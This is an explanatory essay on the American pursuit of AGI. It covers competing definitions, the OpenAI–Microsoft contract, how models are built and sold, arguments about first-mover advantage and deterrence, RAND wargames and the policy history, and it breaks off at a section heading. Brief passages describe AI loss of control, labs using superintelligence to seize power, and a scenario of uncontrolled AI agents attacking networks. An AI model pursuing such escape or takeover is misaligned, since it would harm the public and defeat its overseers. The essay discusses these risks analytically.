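# The American pursuit of artificial general intelligence and the race to sell frontier AI

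## What aiming for AGI first means, and who is doing it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) are trying to build it, or something beyond it, and each wants to do so before the others and any Chinese rival. Many of the people involved believe that whoever succeeds first may gain power that latecomers cannot take back. The companies pay for this work partly by selling each generation of models as it comes out.

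That arrangement is unusual for a technology with military uses. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts it with the history of nuclear energy. Academics supplied the early ideas, the US government built the bomb, and private firms built civilian power plants about a decade later. In AI, private firms lead while people are still finding out what the technology can do.

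### Three tests for AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary model now. AGI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in virtually all domains) are supposed to be fixed levels of ability, but in practice people define the AGI level quite differently.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses a similar definition but requires only performance "at or above human level" and does not require autonomy. Software that drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, with a lawyer checking every page, could count towards RAND's definition but not OpenAI's.

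In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale for AGI based on ability rather than wages. It compares a system with skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A separate scale measures autonomy. The researchers rated that year's chatbots as "emerging" AGI, about level with an unskilled person.

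The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", but "general-purpose AI" is closer. *Tongyong* suggests something that works for many purposes, and the phrase contains no comparison with people. Some Chinese companies do mean AGI in the stronger sense, but when a Chinese policy document calls for *tongyong* AI, the goal may be something that already exists.

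Three imagined systems show how far the tests come apart.

| System | OpenAI's charter | DeepMind's "competent" level | "General-purpose AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that handles many subjects at the level of an unskilled person | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| An assistant as good as a typical professional at most desk work and at learning new skills, which needs a person to assign and check each task | Fails | Passes | Passes |
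| A workforce of programs and robots that outperforms people in most paid jobs unsupervised, but cannot learn a new skill until its maker retrains it | Passes | Arguably fails | Passes |

Forecasts also change with the wording of the question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Progress since then has made both dates poor guides to the future, but these two readings of "human-level" produced forecasts 69 years apart. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues also found that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

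The meaning of "superintelligence" is no more settled, and that could matter a good deal in law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Sanders and Casar, applies the word to AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call that AGI. The bill would therefore cover what OpenAI was founded to build, not only the systems well beyond human ability that "superintelligence" usually refers to.

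### The White House's "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write "artificial intelligence". No system became more capable as a result. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SI under the order is whatever US law already defines as AI. The statute, quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so a spam filter counts as SI.

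The change was partly a matter of taste. Trump had complained about the word "artificial" at an AI summit in July 2025, saying "I can't stand it", according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. A week before signing the order, he argued at the United Nations that the word made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers online to choose between two names, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order also justifies the change on the grounds that American frontier systems have far outgrown what people imagined when the old name came into use. That may well be true of the best models, but it doesn't establish what a system must be able to do to qualify for the new name.

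Officials have used the label accordingly. In November a reporter asked Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, whether an AI error might have grounded the country's flights, and Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) suggests he might have been half joking. The White House's *Lead the World in SI*, a web page of achievements, credits the president with attracting more than $2.7 trillion in "tech and SI investment", meaning investment in technology and ordinary AI. Other federal pages mix the two terms, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "AI". The legal meaning could still change, because the order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

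### When AGI was a contract term

The definition of AGI once had commercial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Their partnership began in 2019 with a $1 billion investment by Microsoft, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft received rights only to OpenAI technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. This restriction was meant to stop an investor from owning such a powerful technology. It also meant that OpenAI's board could vote to deny the company's biggest backer access to its best work.

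The news site The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. Under that definition, a system that could do every job but was sold at a loss would not count as AGI.

A new contract in October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI's board by requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would end the share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft, along with Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to hosting the service that connects other firms' software to OpenAI's models. In exchange, Microsoft gained more freedom to develop its own AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said the contract was "crucially freeing us up to be able to pursue superintelligence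 independently" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*).

The clause has since lost most of its force. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and runs until 2032. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, and Microsoft stops paying one to OpenAI. Because the licence and OpenAI's payments now run to fixed dates, neither company gains much by arguing over whether a model is AGI.

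### What the six companies say they are building

OpenAI's charter commits it to making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and to trying to build AGI itself. The charter also promises that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously got close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence.

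Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tends to avoid the word AGI. Its stated mission is to help the world pass safely through the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or industry did. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the technology as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, each able to work alone for days or weeks. This description goes well beyond the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

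Google pursues AGI through Google DeepMind, whose founders set out in 2010 to "solve intelligence". The lab treats AGI as a measurable engineering target. Its 2025 paper on AGI safety sets out a plan for systems that perform at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on non-physical tasks, two levels above "competent" on the lab's own scale.

Meta calls its goal "personal superintelligence". Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that everyone should have a superintelligent assistant for their own goals, and contrasted this with rivals who want to direct the technology centrally at automating all valuable work. Giella quotes Meta's own AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

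Microsoft wants what Suleyman calls "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control. Microsoft also has a commercial motive. Suleyman expects superintelligence to be "basically the most valuable technology of all time", and he said in the interviews that Dellinger collected that Microsoft could not depend on another company for it indefinitely. In the nearer term, Microsoft aims to rank among the top four AI laboratories.

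xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, has the vaguest aim. It says it exists to understand the universe. Musk often talks about AGI, but the mission statement has no criterion for when the company has achieved its goal.

So the six have similar aims but no shared definition of when AGI has been reached. OpenAI could announce AGI by its charter's standard, and Anthropic could reply, without contradiction, that the "country of geniuses" had yet to arrive. In the meantime, people can observe who has the best model in a given month, and much of the talk about who is "ahead" refers to that.

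### How a frontier model is made, run and sold

The six companies use broadly the same method. Engineers gather huge amounts of text, computer code, images and other data, and cut it into pieces called tokens; in text, a token is a word or part of one. They set up a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called parameters or weights, and have it predict the next token in a passage. Its first guesses are random. After each batch of guesses, a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Doing this over trillions of tokens takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The industry calls this stage "pretraining" and the processing power "compute".

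After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not much use for anything else. Developers next show it examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the weights are adjusted to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or, for mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is right or the program runs. These automatic checks are one reason models have improved so quickly in those two fields. Developers use the same process to teach models to reason at length before answering and to use tools such as a web browser. A model set up to carry out multi-step tasks with tools is called an agent.

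Staff test the finished model for useful and dangerous abilities, and sometimes the company holds it back. In April 2026, Anthropic held back a model named Mythos, which CNAS says found a dangerous number of previously unknown software flaws.

Once a model is on sale, it runs on chips in a data centre and produces each answer one token at a time. Every token takes computing time and electricity, so each extra use costs the seller money, whereas an extra use of a word processor costs almost nothing. People pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, while businesses often pay by the token for an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers can reach it only through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

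CNAS divides the industry into three layers: infrastructure, foundation models and applications. Infrastructure is the chips, data centres and cloud services that rent out computing power, and it includes Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Applications are the products people use, such as ChatGPT or a coding assistant. Google works in all three layers, with its own chips, its Gemini models, and its search engine and office software. OpenAI and Anthropic started with models and rent most of their computing power. Microsoft already had cloud services and office software, and is now trying to build its own foundation models. As of May 2026, CNAS judged that chip companies had already made a great deal of money from AI, while model and application companies had not yet settled how to make a lasting profit.

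Those companies can sell to businesses, consumers or governments. They can also use their models internally, which CNAS counts as a fourth market. CNAS warns that internal use may be less transparent and create risks that governments find difficult to manage. A company might use a model to target its advertising better. It might also use the model to design its successor, and outsiders could know little about the progress of that work until the successor appeared.

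## The argument that the first to reach AGI gains lasting power

A company whose models help to design their successors could pull steadily away from its competitors. The case for reaching AGI first applies the same idea to countries. It has four premises:

1. AGI speeds up AI research, because copies of it can do the researchers' work.
2. The leader's margin over its rivals then grows.
3. The margin converts into economic and military power.
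4. Rivals cannot copy, steal or sabotage the technology in time.

If all four are true, whoever reaches AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If any one is false, being first may still be very profitable, but the winner probably has to keep competing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where it depends largely on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts, but if it takes decades, several projects can make the transition together. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected automated researchers to fit about a decade of algorithmic progress into a year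 or less, and he compared a lead of a few years in superintelligence to the advantage that American-led forces had over Iraq in 1991. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites both men for the view that the first to reach superintelligence could take over the world. It also warns that this possibility alone could set off an arms race, since each superpower has to worry that the other believes in it.

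Anthropic's Dario Amodei holds a milder version. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies gets a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries did better by accepting the offer than by competing. This strategy depends less on the fourth premise than Bostrom's argument does, because the lead only has to last until the bargain is struck. But it also depends on the democracies sticking together and sharing the benefits, and on their adversaries reacting to falling behind by negotiating.

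### How three months can become fifteen

The leader's margin grows if reaching AGI speeds up its research. Suppose two developers improve their models at the same pace, with the follower three months behind, and the leader's research becomes five times as fast once it reaches AGI. By the time the follower reaches AGI three months later, the leader has made another 15 months of progress, measured at the old pace, so its lead has grown from three months to 15.

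The same calculation with a speed-up of 1.5 gives a lead of 4.5 months, which is longer than three months but hard to call decisive.

The gap also depends heavily on whether the follower can copy the leader's method. Suppose the follower learns it after one month, and it works equally well on the follower's slightly weaker model. By then the leader has made five months of progress and the follower one, so the gap has grown from three months to seven. Both then move at the faster pace, and the gap stops growing.

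| What the follower does | Gap with a fivefold speed-up | Gap with a speed-up of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches AGI unaided, after three months | 15 months | 4.5 months |
| Copies the method after one month | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Copies the method at once | 3 months | 3 months |
| Never gets the speed-up (gap after six months) | 27 months | 6 months |

The gaps in the table are in months of progress at the old pace, so they can grow even when the follower is no further behind on the calendar. A follower who reaches AGI unaided and then gets the same fivefold speed-up is 15 months behind in ability but still three months behind on the calendar. A follower who copied after one month is about six weeks behind on the calendar, closer than at the start. The leader's margin in time grows only if the follower lacks something the leader has, such as enough chips to run the automated researchers.

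The example also keeps the speed-up constant. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves the algorithms, the chips and the factories that make the chips, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. The gap in ability would then keep widening even if the follower stayed three months behind on the same path. If research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, the gap narrows again.

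The main question about the first premise is therefore how big the speed-up will be. Rendall and colleagues think the central role of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the explosion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more doubtful. They see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones, and when they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That is decent evidence that agents cannot yet replace a research team, but much weaker evidence against a speed-up of 1.5, which might only require agents to write code and run experiments for people who choose what to study.

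### When leads grow and when they fade

Most arguments about the second premise rely on intuition. One side thinks AGI will spread to everybody, as electricity and the internet did, and the other thinks it will be different. In the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tried to find the conditions under which each side would be right.

Sytsma's model has two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, hardware and, in some versions, capital. These gaps affect one another because better AI is easier to put to use, use teaches developers how to improve it, and the profits pay for more hardware. The gaps also tend to narrow because technology leaks to the follower and money takes time to turn into working data centres.

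Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions because nobody knows how strong these forces are. The runs fell into two groups. In one, the forces of convergence were stronger and early leads faded. In the other, the feedback passed a threshold and even modest leads grew into extreme economic dominance, which Sytsma calls a "decisive economic advantage".

In the model, an intelligence explosion was enough to produce this dominance, but a country could also pull away without self-improving AI, just by using AI widely, learning from the use and reinvesting the profits. Followers could delay or avoid this second kind of dominance, especially if they acted while the gap was small. Dominance that came from an intelligence explosion was generally hard to stop once it had started.

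The model generously assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly, that it works reliably, and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. If people remain necessary for part of the work, better AI produces less growth and the feedback is probably weaker. So Sytsma's results make lasting dominance a serious possibility but give little indication of how likely it is.

In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal makes a similar conditional argument about the countries behind the United States and China. If frontier models keep needing huge amounts of money, energy and computing power, and if AI can rapidly improve itself, Segal expects that the European Union, India, Japan and other middle powers will never catch up. Both conditions are uncertain, and Segal does not assume that superintelligence will arrive.

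### Turning a better model into power

Suppose the margin does grow. The leader then has extraordinary software, and still has to do something with it. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, starts from a world in which AGI exists or is about to, and identifies five mechanisms through which it could shift power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
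- control over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend
- political effects further down the line

Loss of control or AGI's political effects could ruin the country that built it, so the list does not entirely favour the leader. Stokes recommends, among other things, cushioning AGI's effects on society to preserve American cohesion. None of the mechanisms works automatically, because an AGI has to do something valuable more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes thinks converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

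Stokes also divides the contest into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The argument for being first is about the third phase and how long it lasts. Stokes warns that the phases may blur, because AGI might not arrive as a single visible event. That seems likely, given how much definitions of AGI differ. For months, Washington and Beijing could hold different views of which phase they were in.

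It is also unclear who "the leader" would be. Bostrom writes about projects and Aschenbrenner about countries, but in the United States private companies build the models. Segal warns that laboratories with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power themselves. An American company's victory is a victory for the United States only if the company and the government have settled who controls the technology, and Segal thinks they have not. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while American forces were using the company's Claude model in operations in Iran.

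Critics have challenged the military part of the premise in the most detail. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let any country dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. As long as some of the weapons would survive a surprise attack, a weak state can deter a much stronger one, and enormous economic growth from AGI would not change this. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each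 side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win.

To escape from the auction, a country with AGI would need to destroy all of its opponent's nuclear weapons at once or block almost all of them in flight. Fearon thinks both are very unlikely:

- **Destroying them.** The attacker would have to find and hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and buried stores at practically the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, since nobody can rehearse such an attack. The defender can put out decoys, or let a coin toss decide where things go, which no amount of intelligence can predict. It can also disconnect its command systems from outside networks to keep hackers out.
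- **Blocking them.** The defender of a missile shield faces hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Even a perfect shield would leave other routes, such as undersea drones released near ports or small bombs that agents smuggle in beforehand. Worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed already to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself.

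Fearon admits that these replies fail if AGI can do anything, such as control the minds of a country's leaders, but he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems in that case. He argues that policy has to assume some limit on what AGI can do. Otherwise no defence makes sense, and neither does racing, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

This is a persuasive case against the idea that an American AGI would let Washington give orders to Beijing or Moscow. A possible weakness is that the countermeasures take time, and a leader that makes 15 months of progress in three might not leave the defender enough. But the attacker also needs time to build physical sensors and missiles, and many of the defender's submarines are already at sea.

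Fearon's case doesn't apply to every form of dominance. Most countries have no nuclear weapons. He accepts that the first army to use AGI well might take territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. If only one side could break into the other's military networks, its conventional forces could gain a large advantage, at least for a while. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't stop one economy from becoming dependent on another.

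### Copying, theft and sabotage

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt, because rivals could make it false in any of several ways. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This advice makes sense only if theft has a fair chance of working, and China could presumably do the same.

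In the worked example, stealing the leader's finished model would close the gap on the day of the theft, but the thief would still need chips to run it. Segal reports that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing performance in May 2025 and China about 15%. An American leader could therefore run many more copies of the model than a Chinese thief could, and might pull ahead again.

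Rivals could also hold the leader back through sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, bases a theory of deterrence on this threat. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They might begin with secret cyberattacks on model training and go as far as bombing the data centres. Each state knows that the others can do this, so none makes the bid. The three think the superpowers are already in roughly this position.

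MAIM requires governments to believe the first three premises, or at least to fear that they might be true, because no government would bomb a data centre to prevent a minor improvement in AI. But its conclusion is that the fourth premise is false and that no country can win the race by speeding up its own AI development.

Critics of preventive attacks doubt that the threat would work so well. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates for an act that everyone can see, but a saboteur has to act before the rival succeeds and so must judge how close it is. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Fearon, thinks the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, because states will misjudge one another's abilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer.

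Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that a country can hide or harden its AI facilities so that attacks look unlikely to succeed. Threatening to retaliate works badly against secret attacks, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish an unknown attacker. It can see who bombed a data centre, but it may never find out who corrupted a training run. Mueller's third approach is to offer rivals transparency or shared technology so that they have less reason to attack.

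Fearon objects that an attack would not be worth it. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, a nuclear-armed state that comes second keeps its security, so preventing a rival's success does not justify a war. But Miles Brundage warns in his chapter that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. He would reserve military threats for extreme cases, in which a country has broken agreed safety and security standards and created an imminent danger. That would at least make it clearer what triggers an attack.

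*AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues from the AI Futures Project, proposes that states deliberately make themselves vulnerable. Under its plan, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and enters a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Some of the same people wrote the earlier scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which forecast that superhuman AI would have a greater impact than the Industrial Revolution. Larsen, Dean and colleagues expect a race to end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. They agree with Aschenbrenner that the stakes are enormous and the lead could be permanent, but conclude that nobody should race.

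### The rival theory: power from widespread use

Other critics think power will depend more on how widely a country adopts AI than on whether it reaches AGI first. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) says American national security circles tend to imagine a sprint, which the first country to introduce AGI wins, probably within a few years. The paper instead expects "an AI diffusion marathon" and proposes a national strategy for it.

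Diffusion here means the widespread adoption of new technologies, a usage that Culbreth (2026), in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, takes from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues from history that countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States was better at training ordinary engineers to use machine tools in many industries, and it became the leading economy. By analogy, an excellent AI model adds little to national power if few hospitals, factories or army units know how to use it, and a country with slightly worse models in every workplace could be stronger.

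In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind invention. AI has improved enormously since then. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani, they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society.

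Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. A country that discovered ten times as many promising drugs would soon have a long backlog waiting for trials. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some trials and how regulators would have to change to allow it. On this view, an advantage in AI would go partly to the country that was best at reforming its institutions.

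Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. If AGI thinks of a superb way to run a swarm of drones, somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces still have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. More intelligence does not remove the conflicts that arise because people in different parts of an organisation want different things and know different things.

People who expect rapid self-improvement reply that this treats AGI as a passive tool that humans must put to use. A system that can do most cognitive work can also do much of the work of adoption, including rewriting a firm's software, training its staff and preparing documents for regulators. Superintelligence might find ways around obstacles that look fixed. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely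 if developers keep scaling AI without an agreement to slow down. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would be more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Which side is right depends on what causes the delays. Some come from a shortage of skilled work, and AGI would shorten these a lot. Others come from the time it takes for a patient to respond to a drug or for concrete to set, or from people who have a right to refuse. AGI would help less with these, unless governments let it overrule those people. For the next few years, the diffusion theorists seem to have the easier case to make, because existing companies and armies still have to adopt even very capable models. Their case would weaken if AI started to design and run its own laboratories and factories.

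The sprint and marathon theories both allow for one country to gain lasting power, though that country might not be the first to reach AGI. In Sytsma's model, widespread use can itself create a lead that followers never close. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) similarly finds that a country even modestly better at absorbing the costs of AI failures could build up a decisive competitive edge over time.

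### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which people rehearse the arrival of AGI. Between 10 and 16 people with relevant experience meet for two hours, with no preparation. In many runs they play the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis, and they discuss what it means and what to do. They receive new information in a second turn, and at the end they recommend a course of action to the president. Notetakers record the discussion, and researchers compare several runs of the same scenario.

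By October 2025 the team had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, according to RAND's Rich Girven, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic from an AI-designed virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption.

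The scenario that Smith and colleagues ran four times begins with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source, which turns out about a week later to be AI agents that nobody controls. While the source was unknown, participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on states interpreting one another's attacks correctly. A government could mistake an accident for Chinese sabotage and retaliate against China.

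*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) tests the argument for being first more directly. It describes six runs of a scenario in which participants first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

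The participants had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the company really had AGI, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They also debated what would go wrong if China reached AGI first, and wanted a way to tell whether AGI gave its owner a lasting advantage. To speed up American companies, they often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and some considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

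Participants' answers depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an "entente" with China. Amodei uses that word to mean nearly the opposite.

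Six two-hour discussions cannot establish whether the first-mover advantage exists, and the scenario's 12-month deadline may have encouraged participants to think of AGI development as a short race. But the discussions do suggest that officials in a real crisis would choose between confrontation and compromise based on a theory they could not quickly check.

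## How a company goal became American policy

The theory that divided the players in those exercises came to Washington mostly from outside the government. From 2017 on, technology executives, expert commissions and a fairly small circle of advisers turned the goal of a few laboratories into an aim of American policy. Officials still disagree about the aim. Some want the United States to reach AGI before China, while others want the rest of the world to run on American chips and models.

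### China's 2017 plan and OpenAI's pitch

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from then, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by a researcher who studies how companies have used those fears. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the contest could matter at least as much as the space race.

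In 2017, when OpenAI was about two years old, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in government money so that OpenAI could keep up. China had published a plan to lead the world in AI, but that is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. The New Yorker reported that one official later concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI eventually got the billions from Microsoft instead of the government.

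Mark Zuckerberg also invoked competition with China when he testified to the Senate in 2018, after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, harvested Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American firms "fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been trying to win the Chinese government's favor. His warning was not about AGI, but companies have used versions of it against regulation ever since.

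From the start, some researchers were uneasy about talk of an AI race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, whether or not anyone was really racing. The paper accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goals.

### The 2021 commission and the Biden administration

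The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the idea official standing. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and many of its members came from industry. In 2021 it warned that, unless the country acted, China would probably overtake it in AI within a decade. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine, reads that warning as declaring an arms race. The commission wanted more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

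The export controls were the commission's clearest success. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines used to make them. WIRED traced much of the work to a few officials, among them Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Spending rose more slowly than the commission wanted. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

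AGI became central to American policy only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Transformer, officials and their advisers then adopted the argument for building AGI first, and the beliefs that it was close and would arrive suddenly. Think tanks including RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology helped spread these ideas. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about global catastrophes, which also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Dario Amodei credited his "entente strategy" to a RAND draft. People who feared AGI therefore did much to persuade Washington that it had to build AGI before China did. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's account of the foundation's influence somewhat more credible.

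### The "Manhattan Project-like" recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission proposed multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a defence rating that would give priority to orders for AI equipment, but it did not say who would control the finished system.

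One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces. Helberg has since become an under secretary of state.

Congress created no such programme in the following year. The nearest equivalent was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Genesis gives scientists AI tools, government data and supercomputers to speed up their research, but it is not a project to build AGI. Four months after the recommendation, *Superintelligence Strategy* objected that rivals would sabotage an American AGI project rather than let it succeed.

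### The AI Action Plan

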